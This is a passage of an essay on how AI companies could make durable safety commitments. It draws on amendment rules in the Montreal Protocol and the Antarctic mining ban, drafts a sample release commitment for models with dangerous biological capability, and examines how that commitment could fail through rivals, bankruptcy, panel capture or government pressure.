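The double majority for adjustments stops developing countries and other countries from imposing cuts on each other. If 100 developing countries and 50 others voted, the developing countries would have two-thirds of the votes but would still need 26 of the others. The protocol makes adjustments binding on all parties, although Kaniaru and colleagues write that a country can opt out of one. The Vienna Convention does allow countries to opt out of changes to technical annexes.

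Adjustments let the parties correct the weak targets of 1987 quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Amendments have taken much longer. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the parties negotiated for seven years before agreeing in 2016 to cut HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and warm the climate but don't damage the ozone layer. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified that amendment by November 2026.

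The parties have usually tightened the rules, but they can also loosen them. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, adopted in 2018, they made exceptions based on an expert panel's finding that fire protection equipment and a few other uses still needed HCFCs, another group of ozone-damaging chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's text of the changes limits the fire exception to servicing equipment that existed on 1 January 2020. Any country may adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires, so the treaty works much like the saver's fixed minimum.

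This division of labour would suit AI. An expert panel could quickly change the tests and safeguards for a known danger, while changing which dangers the commitment covers would need wider agreement. But seven years is too long to wait when a new danger can appear within months, so the original wording should describe harms broadly.

The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that an AI commitment may lack. Companies quickly developed substitutes for CFCs, some saved money by switching, and richer countries paid poorer ones to comply. An AI company that must withhold its best model may have nothing similar to sell. A good procedure for changing rules does not guarantee compliance. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but in November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat reported a continuing gap between countries' declared emissions of one HFC and the amount in the atmosphere.

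### The Antarctic mining ban

In 1988 the countries that govern Antarctica adopted a convention that would have allowed regulated mining. Australia refused to sign it the following year, and France joined Australia in calling for a ban. By October 1991 the same countries had agreed to prohibit all mineral activity except scientific research, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* recounts.

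The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although many people believe it expires in 2048. The procedure for amending it does change that year, 50 years after the ban took effect. Until then, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every consultative party, meaning every country with a vote on Antarctic affairs. From January 2048, any of them can call a review conference.

Under Article 25 of the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, a majority of all parties must then adopt the change at the conference, including at least 20 (three-quarters) of the 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must then ratify it, including all of the original 26. The newer consultative parties therefore lose their individual vetoes in 2048, but each of the original 26 keeps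 one.

The countries can amend the ban only if the amendment includes a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions, and the ban continues until that regime is in force. An AI company could similarly promise to keep a release condition until a law or an agreement among developers provides another binding way to judge releases. Anthropic says it had hoped that governments would eventually coordinate safeguards, and a clause like this would have kept its pause commitment in place until they did.

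Article 25 also lets any party leave the protocol if a conference adopts an amendment to lift the ban and the amendment has not taken effect within three years. The party must give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. Suppose a conference voted in 2050 to allow mining and one of the original 26 countries refused to ratify the change. Another country could give notice in 2053 and leave in 2055. This limits the power of a single country's veto, but countries can leave this way only after at least 20 of the 26 have supported the amendment.

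The mining ban has survived so far, but this is weak evidence that these clauses work, because mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive and no country has yet had a strong reason to try it. The ban avoids much of the worry about value lock-in, since the minerals stay in the ground and a later generation can still decide to extract them.

### Ratchets, sunsets and defaults

A one-way ratchet makes it easy to tighten a rule and hard to loosen it. This makes sense when too little caution is much worse than too much. But a board that cannot easily undo a mistake may be afraid to tighten the rule. It would be less afraid if it could tighten the rule for a trial year, after which the change would lapse unless an outside body confirmed it. Someone outside the company also has to decide which changes count as tightening, because a company could strengthen one safeguard while weakening a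 more important one.

A sunset clause makes a rule easier to lose, because inaction is enough to end it. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so opponents never had to win a repeal vote. A release condition with a sunset clause would also lapse if the board was deadlocked or did nothing. It is safer to put the expiry date on exceptions, so that the company has to justify each one again to keep it, and to review the condition itself regularly without letting it lapse.

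Delay and notice requirements should apply mainly to changes that loosen a commitment, so that an urgent new safeguard can take effect at once. Requiring an outsider's consent gives stronger protection than delay, provided the outsider does not profit from the release.

Every procedure that depends on a particular body needs a default for when that body is deadlocked or gone. In December 2019 the World Trade Organization's appeals body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. Governments that lost a case could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that could not hear the appeal.

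The arbitration rules in the Antarctic protocol are better designed. If a country in a dispute does not appoint its arbitrator within 40 days, the other side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to do so. If the president is unavailable or comes from one of the countries in the dispute, the job passes to the vice-president and then to the next most senior judge. A country also cannot stop the case by staying away, because the other side can ask the tribunal to continue without it.

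The protocol's arbitration rules also treat silence as consent to some changes. An amendment to the rules normally takes effect after a year unless a consultative party objects or asks for more time. This is reasonable for court procedure but would be reckless for a release condition, because the company could loosen the condition whenever the reviewers were too busy to reply.

### A sample commitment

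The following draft applies these devices to a model with dangerous biological capability. The periods are illustrative.

1. Purpose. The company will not let its models help anyone make or use a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people. Anyone applying this commitment must interpret it to serve that purpose.
2. Trigger. The commitment covers any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make such a weapon. It also covers any model that reaches the danger score on the review panel's current test, and any model for which the panel has no informative test.
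3. Condition. The company will not release a covered model, or use it internally except to test it and build its safeguards, until the panel has tested it for at least 60 days. The panel must certify that determined users reliably fail to get dangerous help and that criminals and terrorists are very unlikely to steal the model. Before the company publishes the weights, the panel must also certify that users cannot remove the safeguards.
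4. Amendment. The board may tighten this commitment immediately, but the change lapses after a year unless the panel confirms it. The company may replace a test or safeguard if the panel certifies that the new one protects at least as well against every serious threat. Any other loosening requires the consent of the board, the panel and both enforcers. The company must publish it 180 days in advance, and it applies only to models whose training starts after that. A change to the purpose or to this clause also requires a court's approval.
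5. Relief. The panel may grant a temporary exception if the company shows that circumstances have changed, that it did not cause the change and that no narrower step would protect the public. A rival's release is not enough by itself. An exception covers named users and a stated task for up to 90 days, and the panel may renew it once. It never allows the company to publish weights.
6. Enforcers. The state attorney general and an independently funded foundation may each inspect the company's records and ask a court to stop a release or remove a panel member who has a conflict of interest. The company must give both enforcers 30 days' notice before any release. It may not transfer a covered model to anyone who has not accepted this commitment.
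7. Default. If the panel is deadlocked or has too few members to act, the company may not release the model. If a seat is empty for 60 days, a named scientific academy fills it. If the academy does not do so within another 30 days, the court does. The court also replaces an enforcer that no longer exists.

If the company only published this text on its website, it would be little more than a vow. The company would need to sign it as a contract with the foundation, and the contract would also need to give the attorney general the right to enforce it. A contract normally requires something from each side, so the foundation could promise to pay for the panel. The company should also put the main terms in its charter, so that a new board cannot break them and pay damages as it could with an ordinary business contract.

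The draft has no escape clause for competition and no expiry date. Instead, it lets the panel update tests and grant narrow exceptions, in the hope that the company will then have less reason to abandon it.

### How the sample commitment could fail

If a rival releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the company cannot match the release, but it can ask for an exception to let vetted laboratories use its own model to prepare treatments. If it wants a weaker rule, it must persuade the panel and both enforcers, wait 180 days and then train a new model. If training takes four months, the wait and the training together take about ten months, and the panel must then test the new model.

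This works reasonably well if the rival only sells access to its model, because a government can still shut that down. If the rival has published the weights, the company's restraint may protect almost nobody, while the company would lose customers and staff and face intense pressure to repeal the commitment. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's argument about pausing alone will consider this the draft's worst defect. An automatic exemption would remove it, but then one reckless company could free all the others from their commitments.

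If someone buys the company's shares, the company is still bound by its contract. A buyer who wants only the model must accept the commitment first, and the foundation can go to court to block the transfer if the buyer refuses. The commitment is most vulnerable in bankruptcy, because American law lets a bankrupt company reject many burdensome contracts, which could leave the foundation with a claim for money instead of a working safeguard. The employees who know how to build the model can also leave and start again elsewhere without accepting the commitment.

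The draft works better when a test becomes obsolete. If every new model gets the top score, the trigger covers them all until the panel finds a better test, which gives the company a strong reason to help find one. In the meantime, the commitment will hold back some harmless models, and the panel may feel pressure to accept a mediocre replacement.

A test that gives false reassurance is more dangerous than one that every model passes. The panel might test whether a model can answer questions about pathogens when the real danger is a model that can run laboratory equipment. The trigger's description of harm covers that model, but this helps only if somebody suspects the danger before release.

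A captured panel would do the most damage through its ordinary approvals. The relief clause limits every exception to 90 days, with one renewal, and rules out publishing weights. But if the panel wrongly certifies that a model meets the release condition, the company can release it to everyone permanently. The enforcers can inspect the records and ask a court to remove a panel member with a conflict of interest. These powers won't help if the members have no formal conflict but have come to share the company's outlook, or if they all hope to work there.

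Requiring a second certificate from a team that the foundation chooses would make capture harder. If each team independently approved 5% of dangerous models by mistake, both would approve 0.25% of them, or one in 400. As with multiple enforcers, shared mistakes would raise the true figure.

A hostile government that wanted to hold the company back could use the attorney general's office to challenge every release. If it also controlled appointments to the panel, it could use the default rule to block all releases by leaving seats empty. The draft therefore gives the power to fill vacancies to a scientific academy and then to a court. A government that also controlled the academy and the courts could still block the company's releases.

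If the government wanted the model for itself, it could pass a law that overrides the contract, or seize the computers. Placing the foundation in another country would protect its records and money, but not a data centre within the government's reach. The company could refuse informal requests and insist on a written order, which would at least give a court something to review. If the courts also obey the government, the company can be sure of keeping a dangerous model from it only by never building one.
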